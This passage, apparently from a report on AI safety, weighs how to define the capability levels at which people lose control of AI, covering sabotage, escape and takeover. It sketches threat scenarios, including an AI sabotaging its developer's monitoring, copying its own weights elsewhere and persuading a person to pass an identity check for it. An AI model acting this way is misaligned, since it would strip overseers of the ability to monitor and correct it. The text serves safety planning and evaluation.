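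Two existing vocabularies come close to describing when people lose control. The first is the share of decisions that AI leads, which Anthropic measures for research, but no share obviously marks that point. The second is supremacy, the level at which people only slow the work down. Supremacy creates pressure to remove people, but a society can resist it. For example, human chess championships continue even though programs passed the best players long ago.

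Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's idea of practical irreversibility is closer to the actual fear, that people could no longer take the decisions back. But it describes the state of the world rather than any AI's ability, and people might discover they had reached that state only when they tried to reverse something. For this scenario, listing the decisions that people must be able to take back is probably more honest than naming a level.

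### The case for one common scale

Real events may combine several scenarios. An AI could sabotage its developer's monitoring, copy its weights elsewhere while the monitoring is impaired, and have the copies do research on a better model, which might lead to takeover and extinction. Someone who states the capability level for the first step as a share of work, the second as a list of abilities and the third as an automation milestone may be unable to tell which step AI will be capable of first. A single scale would at least put the steps in order.

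People who plan safeguards have the same need. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt recommends his levels for discussing whether particular safeguards would work at different capability levels. He expected 3x AI to arrive more than a year before very generally superhuman AI, a claim that requires a shared scale. Few officials will learn nine vocabularies, and each additional one makes misunderstanding more likely.

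This is a good argument for a common scale, but it doesn't show that the scale can be used to state a prerequisite. To place sabotage or escape on it, somebody has to estimate how its levels correspond to the abilities each scenario needs. Such estimates have a poor record, as Greenblatt's attempt to convert a 3x AI into hours showed. A writer can use both kinds of level by stating the prerequisite in specific terms, then giving a rough position on the common scale, marked as a guess.

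### What would change the ratings

The most useful evidence about escape would be a realistic test of the whole sequence, which AISI names as future work. If a model passed every part but failed the whole sequence, the list would be missing an ability. If a model failed a part but still completed the sequence, perhaps by persuading a person to pass the identity check for it, the list would include an ability that escape doesn't require. The second result would be worse, because developers could no longer use a failed part as evidence that a model can't escape.

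The sabotage rating assumes that more AI-led work means more chances to do damage. Evaluators inside several companies could compare the share of work AI leads with the rate at which reviewers miss planted flaws. If companies with a high share caught flaws as often as the others because they had built better checks, the rate of missed flaws alone would be the better measure.

For AI research that speeds itself up, Eth and Davidson want companies to measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders. Those records would show whether each doubling is taking more or less research than the last. If progress accelerated for a long time while people were still essential, the measured pace of progress would be a better reference point than full automation, which would come too late.

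A general score would rate higher throughout the table if it reliably predicted hacking, concealment and long-term planning in models that evaluators had not used to build it. Takeover would need different evidence, which researchers could gather by simulating conflicts between teams of AI agents and varying the agents' speed, number and underlying model one at a time. If all three advantages required much the same defences, a threat model could stop distinguishing the forms of superintelligence.
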